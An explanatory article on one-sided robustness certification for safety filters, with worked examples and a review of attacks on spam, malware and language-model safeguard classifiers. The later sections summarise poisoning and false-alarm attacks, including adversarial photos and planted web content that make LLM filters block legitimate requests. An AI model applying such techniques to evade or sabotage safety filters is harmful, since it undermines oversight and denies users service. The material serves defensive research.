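# One-sided robustness certification: proving only that harmful inputs cannot be passed off as harmless

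## Safety filters, attacks on them and robustness certificates

One-sided robustness certification is a family of machine-learning methods for proving that an attacker cannot pass off a harmful input as harmless by making limited changes to it. The proofs concern safety filters, which are classifiers that score an input for harm and block it when the score exceeds a threshold. Examples include spam filters, malware detectors and the classifiers that screen requests to chatbots.

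Researchers have mostly tried to prove that no small change to an input can alter a filter's verdict, whether harmful or benign. One-sided methods prove this only for harmful inputs. A spammer who wants mail delivered has little use for making other people's mail look like spam, so extending the proof to ordinary mail adds little security and may well reduce accuracy. The practical question is how much more harmless traffic a filter lets through when the guarantee covers only harmful inputs.

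### The score, the threshold and the two errors

Every filter of this kind computes a number, the harm score, from its input and compares it with a threshold. In older spam filters, the score was a weighted sum. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, describes two such filters, in which each word of an email adds its own weight to the total. Words more common in spam have positive weights and words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones, and the filter blocks the email if the total exceeds the threshold. Newer filters compute the score with a neural network instead.

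Such a filter can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a harmful input, which is a miss, or block a benign one, which is a false alarm. Suppose a filter with scores between 0 and 1 receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful and 900 benign. With made-up but plausible numbers, three settings of the threshold might give these counts:

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, passed (misses) | Benign, blocked (false alarms) | Benign, passed |
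|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 90 | 810 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 27 | 873 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 3 | 897 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 stops the filter from blocking 87 benign inputs but lets 27 more harmful ones through. To reduce both errors at once, the designer has to improve how the filter scores inputs.

The right setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) penalized a spam filter one unit for a miss and 10, 100 or 1,000 units for a false alarm, since losing a real email is much worse than reading one piece of spam. Under the paper's utilities, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1, about 50 to 1 or about 500 to 1, respectively. On a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, misses rose from 94 to 124 to 165 as the false-alarm penalty increased,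 while false alarms fell from two to one at the middle penalty and remained at one at the highest.

Operators often fix a tolerable false-alarm rate first and accept whatever miss rate results. Lowd and Meek set theirs at 10% and attributed part of it to users mislabelling their own mail. A filter in front of a popular chatbot can tolerate far fewer false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic calibrated classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and they regarded an earlier version's 0.38% refusal rate as an obstacle to deployment. A certification method that blocks even 2% or 3% of benign inputs would be hard to use in that setting.

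### Changes an attacker can make

The counts above describe inputs that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial change is one that someone makes to an input in order to change the filter's verdict. Proving anything about such changes requires first defining the perturbation set, which contains every changed version of an input that the attacker is assumed to be able to produce.

For images, the usual choice is a norm ball, meaning every image within a fixed distance of the original. The distance can be the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), the straight-line distance between the images treated as lists of numbers (ℓ2), or the sum of the sizes of all the individual changes (ℓ1). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range of 255 levels,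 or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

Distances of this sort make little sense for a program, which either requests a permission or does not. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) study Android malware and let the attacker add any amount of code from benign apps but remove nothing, because deleting components may stop the malware from working. Herzog and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which inserted content alone lowered a PDF malware detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. For text, Dalvi and colleagues tried both adding words and, to preserve the sales pitch, replacing existing words with synonyms.

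A robustness proof covers only the changes in its perturbation set. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can remove or obfuscate code as well as add it, but they leave removal and obfuscation out of scope. A guarantee against added code, however strong, therefore doesn't cover either.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters a given verdict. For a harmful input that the filter blocks, if the lowest harm score among all versions in the set is still above the threshold, no version passes. The set usually contains too many versions to check one by one, and a norm ball contains infinitely many.

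An attack program searches the set for a version with a low score. If it finds one below the threshold, the filter can be beaten at that input. If it finds none, the search may still have missed one. Cohen and colleagues make this point about defences that rely on testing, many of which were broken by stronger attacks after publication. A verification method instead computes a lower bound on the minimum score in the set. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes attacks as over-estimating this minimum and verification as under-estimating it. When the lower bound clears the threshold, no attack within the set can beat the filter at that input, including attacks not yet invented.

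The annual competition for verification tools builds this distinction into its scoring. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for proving a property or producing a working counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound", a description that also fits failed attacks in general.

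A missing certificate shows a weakness only if the method is complete, meaning that a successful attack exists on every input it fails to certify. But complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so in the worst case its running time is likely to grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods therefore use a conservative bound and sometimes fail to certify inputs that are safe.

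Suppose the filter from the table, with its threshold at 0.5, gives a harmful input a score of 0.9, and a verification method shows that the score stays above 0.5 under every change of size up to 0.7. Then 0.7 is the certified radius of that input. It is a lower bound on the size of the smallest change that defeats the filter, which might actually be 1.1.

The same calculation can be done for all 100 harmful inputs, of which the filter blocks 90. The certified detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that the filter both detects and certifies at a given attack size. If 60 have a certified radius of at least 0.5 and 35 have a radius of at least 1.0, the rate is 60% at size 0.5 and 35% at size 1.0. At size zero it is 90%, the plain detection rate. The benign pass rate is the share of unattacked benign inputs that get through, here 873 of 900, or 97%. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked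 inputs of both classes that the filter classifies correctly, here 90 plus 873 out of 1,000, or 96.3%.

Clean accuracy can mislead when most traffic is benign. In the table it rises to 96.7% at a threshold of 0.8, even though the filter now misses three times as many harmful inputs. The certified detection rate can also mislead. Lowering the threshold increases certified radii, because a harmful input's score must fall further before the input passes, but it also blocks more benign inputs. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* that a filter blocking everything has an infinite certified radius on every harmful input but passes no benign input. A certified detection rate therefore means little without the benign pass rate at the same threshold.

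### Two routes to a certificate

One way to certify a harmful verdict is to bound the network's output over the whole perturbation set. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, gives each input value a range and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b, and the attacker can set a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The neuron's lowest possible value is −0.1, from the smallest a and the largest b, and its highest is 0.9, from the largest a and the smallest b. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, so the next layer receives the range 0 to 0.9. The last layer produces a range for the harm score, and if the lower end is above the threshold, the harmful verdict is certified. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network normally. However, the bounds are loose because the method lets each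 neuron reach its extreme independently of the others, in combinations that no actual input produces, and the looseness grows with depth. Tighter methods track how neurons depend on each other, or split the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. Li and colleagues report that interval bounds are too loose to be useful on ordinary large networks, but come close to the best certificates of their class on networks trained with such bounds in mind.

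The other route, randomized smoothing, never looks inside the network. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies every copy, and takes the most common verdict as the answer. The resulting smoothed classifier is a different classifier from the one underneath, and the certificate belongs to the smoothed one. If the top class wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B, Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the answer, where

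$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle (50% becomes 0, and 90% becomes about 1.28). The radius is half the noise level times the distance on the curve between the winning verdict's share, p_A, and the runner-up's, p_B. A filter has only two verdicts, so p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ at 0.5, the radius is zero if 50% of the noisy copies are judged harmful, about 0.64 if 90% are, and about 1.16 if 99% are.

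The proof uses the worst case, which is the underlying classifier that would lose votes fastest as the attacker moves the input. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the change. Even in this case, the winning verdict keeps more than half of the votes until the change reaches size R. The formula is also tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone.

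Output bounding gives a deterministic proof but is hard to apply to large networks. Among the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list, the malware classifiers have between about 100,000 and 1.5 million parameters and the sentence classifier about 4,000, all far fewer than in a modern language model. Smoothing works with a network of any size, but its vote shares are estimated by sampling, so its certificates hold only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per input for 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. Noise also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Their ImageNet classifier for radius 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified correct answer on 49% of images. For radius 1.0 they needed more noise, and the figures fell to 57% and 37%. Those certificates covered every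 class, a burden that one-sided methods try to avoid.

### Where the one-sided view came from

Spam researchers treated attacks as one-sided well before anyone was issuing certificates for neural networks. Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary that can alter malicious messages but not innocent ones. The adversary gains 20 units of utility for each spam message that the filter passes and nothing for any other outcome. Each word it adds reduces its utility by one unit, so it will add up to 20 words to get a message through.

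With a penalty of 10 units for each false alarm, the standard filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the adversary added its words. False alarms stayed at two because the adversary had not changed the legitimate mail. In the table of counts, the attack moved all the blocked spam from "harmful, blocked" to "harmful, passed" and left both benign columns unchanged.

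Lowd and Meek measured how much effort such attacks take, using filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. If the score is a sum of word weights, a spammer can keep the sales pitch and append words with negative weights until the total drops below the threshold. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, presumably because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Words that are common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. With the best such list for each filter, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past one filter, and adding 149 words did the same for the other, without any test messages. An attacker who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed only 29 words for the first filter and 9 for the second, after 60,000 to 70,000 queries.

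The filter that nine words could defeat was nevertheless the more accurate of the two on untampered mail, where it missed 31% fewer spam messages at the same false-alarm rate. It was vulnerable because it gave a number of words very large negative weights, so each of those words could cancel a lot of evidence of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that flags innocent-looking messages likely to be disguised spam. Under the added-words attack, it cut the number of missed spam messages from 481 to 93, with no false alarms. Lowd and Meek objected that this defence assumes an attacker who knows everything about the original filter, plays the optimal strategy against it and doesn't know it has changed. They found that only frequent retraining was effective. It returned both of their filters to roughly their original detection rates, in a test where the new attacks used the same word lists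 as the attacks in the retraining data.

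## What a one-sided guarantee promises, and whether attackers push only one way

One-sided certification does not prove that benign verdicts are robust, on the assumption that nobody will attack them, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model of spam filtering. Whether it is safe to omit that proof depends on what the certificate covers and who might gain from a false alarm.

### Two definitions of the guarantee

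Let s(x) be the harm score of an input x and t the threshold. Pfrommer and colleagues use the term "sensitive class" for the class whose verdicts need protection, which for a safety filter is the harmful one. They count a filter as certifiably robust at a blocked input x, with radius r, if

$$s(x+\delta) > t \quad \text{for every change } \delta \text{ with } \lVert \delta \rVert < r.$$

The bars denote the designer's chosen measure of size, such as the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. A two-sided definition would add a matching condition that the scores of inputs the filter passes must stay at or below t.

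Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) don't use a radius in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They study Windows malware, where the size of a change hardly matters to the attacker. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can change any number of them as long as the program still works. By contrast, someone who alters a bank's logo in a phishing email has to keep the change small, because the victim will look at the logo.

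Gimenez and colleagues therefore start from a set M of transformations available to the attacker, such as adding a section to the program file. They write P ⪯ P′ when transformations from M can turn program P into program P′. A detector is robust if, for every such pair,

$$s(P) \ge t \;\Longrightarrow\; s(P') \ge t.$$

If the detector flags a program as malicious, it also flags every program the attacker can make from it, in any number of steps.

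The radius-based definition applies to one input at a time, and a filter may have a large radius at one harmful input and a tiny one at another. Gimenez and colleagues' definition applies to the whole detector, so a single counterexample is enough to show that the detector doesn't meet it. If a detector does meet it, every piece of malware it detects is certified, so its certified detection rate equals its plain detection rate.

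Without a radius, something else has to limit the attacker. If the attacker could reverse every step, P could become P′ and P′ could become P, so the detector would have to give both the same verdict and the guarantee would no longer be one-sided. If the attacker could turn any program into any other, the only robust detectors would be one that blocks everything and one that passes everything. The definition is useful for malware because adding content is much easier than removing it. Gimenez and colleagues note that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a program automatically. Removing some of the functions it imports requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware from a developer may not have.

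### What the definitions allow

Both definitions constrain only what happens to inputs that the filter blocks, so a filter that passes everything satisfies them trivially. Such a filter is easy to spot because its certified detection rate is zero. A filter that blocks everything also satisfies both definitions, and only its benign pass rate shows the problem.

The guarantee does not cover harmful inputs that the filter misses before any attack. With its threshold at 0.5, the example filter misses 10 of the 100 harmful inputs. An attacker who can choose among harmful inputs can look for one of those, or rewrite a request from scratch instead of editing one that the filter recognizes. The certified detection rate on a test set is therefore not the chance that the filter will stop a determined attacker.

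Certificates also apply to wrong verdicts. If a detector that meets Gimenez and colleagues' definition mistakes a harmless program for malware, its developer can't reverse the verdict by adding content, just as a criminal can't do so for real malware.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside the perturbation set. Pfrommer and colleagues ran one of their tests on malware files displayed as images, with one pixel per byte. An ℓ1 radius of r then covers arbitrary changes to up to r bytes of the file. But reordering unrelated instructions can alter a great many bytes, so Pfrommer and colleagues expect no immediate practical impact.

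A detector that is robust against any amount of added content may still be vulnerable to substitutions. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces calls to one Windows function with calls to an equivalent one. This lowers one function's count and raises the other's, so the proof, which covers only additions, doesn't apply. They describe their method as certifiably robust on the assumption that defenders update their risk analysis as attackers gain new capabilities. If defenders don't, the proof remains correct but covers less and less of what attackers do.

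### Certified detection at every threshold

A filter can achieve a high certified detection rate by blocking too much. To expose this, Pfrommer and colleagues plot that rate against both the size of the change and the threshold. Their plot, the asymmetric certified accuracy surface, extends the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard plot of the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies.

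The table below shows a few points on such a surface for the example filter. The certified rates at thresholds 0.3 and 0.8 did not appear earlier and, like the rest of the example, are made up.

| Threshold | Benign pass rate | Detected, no attack | Certified at size 0.5 | Certified at size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 97% | 78% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 90% | 60% | 35% |
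| 0.8 | 99.7% | 70% | 24% | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the certified detection rate at size 1.0 from 6% to 55%, but it also raises the share of benign inputs blocked from 0.3% to 10%. The model is the same at both thresholds, so the higher detection rate is not evidence of a more robust model.

Pfrommer and colleagues can compute the whole surface for their own convex classifiers, but they found that doing so for conventional methods takes too much computation. For comparisons, they use a single slice, at the threshold where a filter is equally accurate on both classes. In the table, this threshold would lie between 0.3 and 0.5, where the filter blocks roughly 94% of harmful inputs and passes roughly 94% of benign ones.

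Setting the threshold for equal accuracy makes different methods comparable, but few operators would run a filter at that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated theirs to refuse 0.1% of chatbot conversations, not 6%. A method that does best at the balanced threshold might do worse than others at a higher one, so balanced results are weak evidence of how much harmless traffic a deployed filter would let through.

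### Unequal costs and unequal directions

One-sided certification differs from ordinary cost-sensitive learning, which trains a classifier to avoid its more serious errors, such as mistaking a cancerous lesion for a benign one, but assumes no attacker. Zhang and Evans (2018) expected standard cost-sensitive classifiers to fail against attacks, and their experiments in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* supported this. Dalvi and colleagues' standard spam filter also accounted for some errors being worse than others, yet the added words defeated it completely.

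Zhang and Evans instead assign a cost to an attacker changing an input of one class so that the classifier puts it in another. For a one-sided guarantee, the cost is one for making harmful inputs look benign and zero for making benign inputs look harmful.

The error that does more harm in ordinary use may not be the one an attacker tries to cause. Dalvi and colleagues treated false alarms as the worse error, but the adversary in their model could alter only spam, so a certificate for their filter would have to cover its spam verdicts. The harm from ordinary errors is a reason to move the threshold, but the attacker's aims determine which verdicts need a proof.

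*Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) uses "asymmetric robustness" in an unrelated sense, for certificates that cover larger changes in some directions than in others. These certificates can protect any verdict, including a benign one. For example, a classifier might tolerate a large increase in a pixel's brightness but only a small decrease, and a region that extends equally in both directions from the original image can't capture that difference. A malware detector that is robust only against added content is asymmetric in both senses.

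### Attacks that get harmless inputs blocked

Pfrommer and colleagues justify leaving benign verdicts unproved by arguing that someone writing a spam email will try to make it look legitimate, "never conversely". They apply similar logic to malware, hate speech, insurance claims and financial fraud, among other things. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about filters for language models in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. They consider a user unlikely to disguise a safe request as a harmful one, because the filter would reject it, so they certify the harmful verdicts and only measure how the filter treats ordinary safe requests.

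Both arguments assume that the attacker is the person submitting the input, but a third party may want someone else's input blocked. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) give the example of a merchant who wants a security system to block sales traffic to a competitor's web store. They call attacks that cause misses "integrity attacks" and attacks that cause false alarms "availability attacks".

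Barreno and colleagues also separate attacks on a filter's training from attacks on a finished filter. A certificate is about changes to the input of a fixed filter. If the attacker corrupts the filter itself, a certificate computed beforehand no longer applies, regardless of which verdicts it covered.

Several early examples involve corrupted filters. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, studied systems that automatically write signatures, which are patterns for recognizing malicious traffic. In what they called an allergy attack, the attacker manipulates such a system into denying service to the network it protects.

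In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. By controlling 1% of the training messages, they made it misclassify so much legitimate mail that it would be useless to most users. The attack messages were large, which might have made the attack easier to detect. In a narrower attack, someone who knew a lot about a particular email could keep it out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time. A company competing for a contract might use this to hide rival bids.

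Ordinary spammers also have a motive to cause false alarms. Nelson and colleagues point out that enough false alarms will drive users to switch the filter off, and then all the spam gets through. An attack on benign inputs can therefore lead to the misses that one-sided certification is meant to prevent.

Antivirus companies have faced such attacks in practice. A 2015 Reuters investigation, carried by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, described several. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined ordinary printer code on customers' computers. Microsoft's head of anti-malware research, Dennis Batchelder, took about six hours to trace the error to a doctored lookalike that Microsoft had earlier judged malicious. His team eventually found thousands of good files altered to look bad. AVG, another antivirus company, received about four waves of bad samples a year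 for roughly four years.

Two former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab, a large Russian antivirus company, had tricked its rivals in this way for more than a decade. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation false and said an unknown source had caused false alarms in its own products in 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. The culprits remain unidentified, but Microsoft, AVG, Avast and Kaspersky Lab all reported such attacks.

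Antivirus companies were vulnerable because they trusted each other's verdicts. In a 2010 experiment, Kaspersky Lab labelled ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal, a service that pools verdicts from different companies. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had also labelled them malicious, according to iTnews. Boris Sharov, chief executive of the rival firm Dr.Web, described a similar test to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015). He said Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did.

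Researchers paid less attention to false alarms than to misses. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* described availability attacks like the one on SpamBayes as "quite rare" in the field. Interest in false alarms has grown since companies began putting filters in front of language models.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that an attacker who can tamper with other people's requests can make Llama Guard 3, an openly available filter from Meta, reject more than 97% of them. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the original Llama Guard, which suggests that its developers had not been working on this problem. However, the attacker needs both the filter's internal parameters and a way into the victim's software or prompt templates, and someone with that much access could do plenty of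 other damage. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose parameters are secret, succeeded 12% to 16% of the time. Attacks developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o less than 1% of the time.

An attacker can make a filter reject users' requests without breaking into anything, if users pick up tampered material themselves. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made barely visible changes to harmless everyday photographs and tested them on four filters that judge images and text together. With full access to the filter under attack, they got it to reject 76% to 86% of realistic requests containing the photographs, without knowing in advance what the requests would say. A rival company could post such images online and wait for the target's customers to use them. The images rarely fooled any filter other than the one they were made for (0.7% to 3.7% of the time), so the rival's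 own filter would be largely unaffected.

Outsiders can also attack through the web pages and files that an AI agent reads for its user. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that planted content can stall an agent's filter, so the operator has to either let actions through unchecked or block legitimate ones. Neither a one-sided nor a two-sided certificate helps against this attack, because it delays the filter's verdict instead of changing it.

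The photographs are the clearest case for certifying benign verdicts, because the attacker makes a small change to a benign input and leaves the filter alone. But today's certificates cover much smaller changes than this attack uses. Shi and colleagues changed each colour value in an image by up to 8 or 16 levels out of 255. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, changing every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on only 37% of photographs at a distance of 1.0. Bounding the output directly is no easier, since these filters are large networks. An operator who insisted on two-sided certificates would probably lose accuracy and still be open to this attack.

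### Appeals, cleaner data and protected inputs

False alarms are often easier to correct than misses, because people whose legitimate requests fail tend to complain, while successful attackers keep quiet. Microsoft learned of its printer problem from customers' calls. Zhang and colleagues advise users who notice many failed requests to have someone check the whole system by hand. Appeals and human review can restore what the filter blocked, but they can't undo harm that a missed input has already caused.

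This only works if somebody notices in time. A company whose bid lands in a spam folder may never find out, and Nelson and colleagues observe that typical users rarely look there. Zhang and colleagues worry particularly about finance and healthcare, where a blocked request could cause serious losses or damage public health. Shi and colleagues could usually choose which violation the filter reported, including violent and sexual offences, so the service might penalise an innocent user as well as reject the request.

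When attackers corrupt a filter's data, the natural remedy is to check the data. Nelson and colleagues tested how each message affected the filter before training on it, and left out the messages that did a lot of damage. This greatly reduced the effect of their broad attack. Antivirus companies became less willing to accept competitors' verdicts and spent more on weeding out false alarms. AVG stopped receiving bad samples after it installed filters for them and improved its detection engine. By 2015, security executives regarded false alarms as much less of a problem, though none of these remedies involved a certificate.

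Quick fixes to a finished filter have worked less well. Compressing or blurring the doctored photographs before checking them lowered the attack's success rate from 78% to between 61% and 71%. Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that other researchers had developed against misses. These weakened the attack but also cut detection of harmful inputs to below 30% and raised the false alarm rate on untampered inputs to above 10%.

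An operator could also guarantee that a small set of important benign inputs will pass, and leave the rest unproved. Antivirus companies already do something similar. Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity that they compare incoming samples with a collection of known good files, and admitted that no company can collect every good file. Such a list could have protected Microsoft's customers, because their copies of the printer code were unaltered, but it would not have helped with the photographs, which no longer match the originals.

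To protect altered inputs as well, the operator would have to certify the core out to some radius. Any harmful input within that radius would then pass too, so the core can include only inputs far from anything harmful. If the filter reads text or images from the public, the operator may struggle to find many such inputs worth protecting.

### Where the premise holds

The assumption that nobody tries to get harmless inputs flagged as harmful is safest when the person submitting an input is the only one who can shape it and the main one harmed if the filter blocks it. This is true of a chatbot user typing a request, which is the case Kumar and colleagues have in mind, and of a fraudster filing an insurance claim. It is also true of spam filters once training is over, since a spammer can't edit other people's mail, but not if the filters keep learning from messages that anyone can send.

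The premise that attackers only try to pass harmful inputs off as harmless is doubtful for agents and for services that handle images or documents from the open web, especially if they use a filter whose parameters are public. Operators of such services could reduce the risk by offering a quick appeal and by keeping the parameters secret, since the attacks transfer poorly between unrelated models.

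Some attackers have also tried to make antivirus products flag benign files as malicious. They worked through shared samples and verdicts, so certificates for benign files would not have stopped them. Two-sided certification would be worthwhile only where outsiders can alter benign inputs directly, a wrongful block does lasting damage, and the certified radius is as large as the changes attackers actually make. The attack on image filters may meet the first two conditions, but its changes are far larger than the certified radius.

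## Where the gain on harmless inputs can come from

Giving up the proof for benign verdicts may let more benign traffic through, depending on how the two-sided system handled inputs that it scored as benign but couldn't certify. Computing certificates doesn't by itself change how a filter behaves.

Many systems let an input pass even when its benign verdict has no certificate, and only record the missing certificate in a log or a table of results. Academic tests generally work like this, reporting clean accuracy and certified accuracy as separate figures. If the operator of such a system stops certifying benign verdicts but keeps the same model and threshold, exactly the same inputs pass as before, and the only gain is some saved computing time.

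A more cautious system might block an uncertified input, or escalate it to a slower model or a human reviewer. Dropping the benign proof then lets through every input that the system stopped only for being uncertified.

### A worked example with two margins

Suppose the scores of harmful and benign inputs are normally distributed with means of 2 and −2 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can shift any score up or down by at most e. The operator wants to detect and certify 95% of harmful inputs.

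To certify a harmful input, the filter needs its score to exceed the threshold t by more than e. Since 95% of harmful scores lie above 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, the operator sets

$$t = 2 - 1.645 - e.$$

A one-sided filter passes a benign input whenever its score is at most t. A two-sided filter that passes only what it can certify must also leave room for an upward shift, so the score has to be at most t − e. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, the benign pass rates are

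$$\text{one-sided: } \Phi(2.355 - e), \qquad \text{two-sided: } \Phi(2.355 - 2e).$$

| Largest shift, e | Threshold | Benign pass rate, one-sided | Benign pass rate if passes need a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attacker) | 0.355 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | −0.145 | 96.8% | 91.2% |
| 1 | −0.645 | 91.2% | 63.9% |

With e at 0.5, the one-sided filter stops 32 of every 1,000 benign inputs and the two-sided filter stops 88. With e at 1, the one-sided filter stops 88 and the two-sided filter stops 361. The one-sided filter stops far fewer, but without an attacker it would stop only 9. Dropping the benign proof removes the margin that protects benign verdicts, but the margin that protects harmful verdicts remains and still causes the filter to stop many benign inputs.

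The 56 extra inputs that the two-sided filter stops at e = 0.5 have scores between −0.645 and −0.145. If the operator escalates them, an outsider can still push benign inputs with lower scores into the escalation band, but those inputs are guaranteed never to be blocked outright.

Blocking the 56 inputs gives no such guarantee. The filter then behaves exactly like one with its threshold at −0.645, and an outsider can push a benign input from just below that threshold to just above it. This filter also certifies 98.4% of harmful inputs, more than the operator asked for. The operator could raise the threshold by 0.5 and return to 95% certified detection and a benign pass rate of 96.8%. So if the two-sided system blocks what it can't certify, part of the apparent gain from one-sided certification comes only from a higher threshold.

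### Why only the total margin matters

In the table, the one-sided filter at e = 1 and the two-sided filter at e = 0.5 both pass 91.2% of benign inputs, because the pass rate depends only on the total margin, which is 1 in both cases.

Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) proved in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* that a similar rule holds in a much more general setting. The defender sees a long sequence of symbols and must decide which of two random sources produced it, using only how often each symbol occurs. The attacker can distort sequences from one source by up to Δ₀ per symbol on average, and sequences from the other by up to Δ₁. This describes, for example, disputes over which camera took a photograph, where a forger may want to remove one camera's fingerprint or implant another's.

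The distance between the sources is the least average change that turns one source's symbol frequencies into the other's. If this distance is at most Δ₀ + Δ₁, the attacker's total budget across the two sources, no decision rule can make both error rates shrink exponentially as the sequences get longer. How the budget is divided between the sources does not affect this limit. A one-sided problem sets the benign budget to zero, which halves the separation the defender needs if the two budgets would otherwise be equal.

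The sum rule requires the measure of change to be a metric, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Squared differences don't meet this requirement, so with them two budgets of 1 can combine to anything from 2 to 4. Tondi and colleagues also assume fixed sources and very long sequences, so their theorem doesn't predict how a trained network will perform. But it suggests that the pattern in the example isn't limited to bell curves.

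### Gains from changing the model

The worked example keeps the model fixed. A designer who no longer has to protect benign verdicts can also train a different model.

Two-sided certified training penalizes a network when the worst-case score of any training input falls on the wrong side of the threshold. A one-sided objective can use worst-case scores for harmful inputs and ordinary scores for benign ones, so none of the network's capacity goes to keeping benign scores low under attack. If this moved the average benign score in the example from −2 to −2.5, the one-sided pass rate at e = 1 would rise from 91.2% to 96.8%, the same gain as halving the attacker's strength. The improvement isn't guaranteed, because a network that keeps harmful scores high under every permitted change may also give high scores to benign inputs that resemble harmful ones.

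Some architectures, such as the convex classifiers of Pfrommer and colleagues, can certify only one class. A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so the tangent plane at a harmful input gives a lower bound on the score nearby but no upper bound. In monotone malware detectors, added content can raise the score but never lower it. Both designs let the score rise quickly, which a network built for two-sided certificates can't do. They also restrict what the filter can learn, so they help only if the restriction suits the data.

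With more than two classes, a filter can also ignore confusions that do no harm. Suppose a mail filter sorts attachments into ransomware, spyware and benign files. An attacker who makes ransomware look like spyware gains nothing, because the filter blocks both. Ordinary certification must still rule out that change, but a one-sided certificate only has to rule out a benign verdict. Designers can use a cost matrix to specify which confusions matter. A filter with only two classes has no harmless confusions to ignore, so under randomized smoothing a harmful verdict has the same certified radius whether or not anyone also certifies benign verdicts.

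### Fixing the certified miss rate first

The operator in the example fixed the certified detection rate and then passed as many benign inputs as possible. Statisticians call this approach Neyman-Pearson classification, which caps the more serious error and then minimizes the other. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) lists spam filtering among the method's uses.

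For a one-sided filter, the serious error is failing to detect and certify a harmful input. Let <u>s</u>(x) be the proven lower bound on the harm score s(x) over the perturbation set. The problem is then to

$$\text{minimize } P\big(s(x) > t \mid \text{benign}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\underline{s}(x) \le t \mid \text{harmful}\big) \le \alpha.$$

The cap α is the certified miss rate, or one minus the certified detection rate. It was 5% in the example.

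Cost-sensitive learning instead assigns a weight to each type of error and minimizes the weighted total. The operator has to know the weights, and *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that the method sets no explicit limit on the rate of the worse error. The operator of a safety filter may find it easier to name a tolerable miss rate than to say how many wrongly blocked requests are as bad as one miss.

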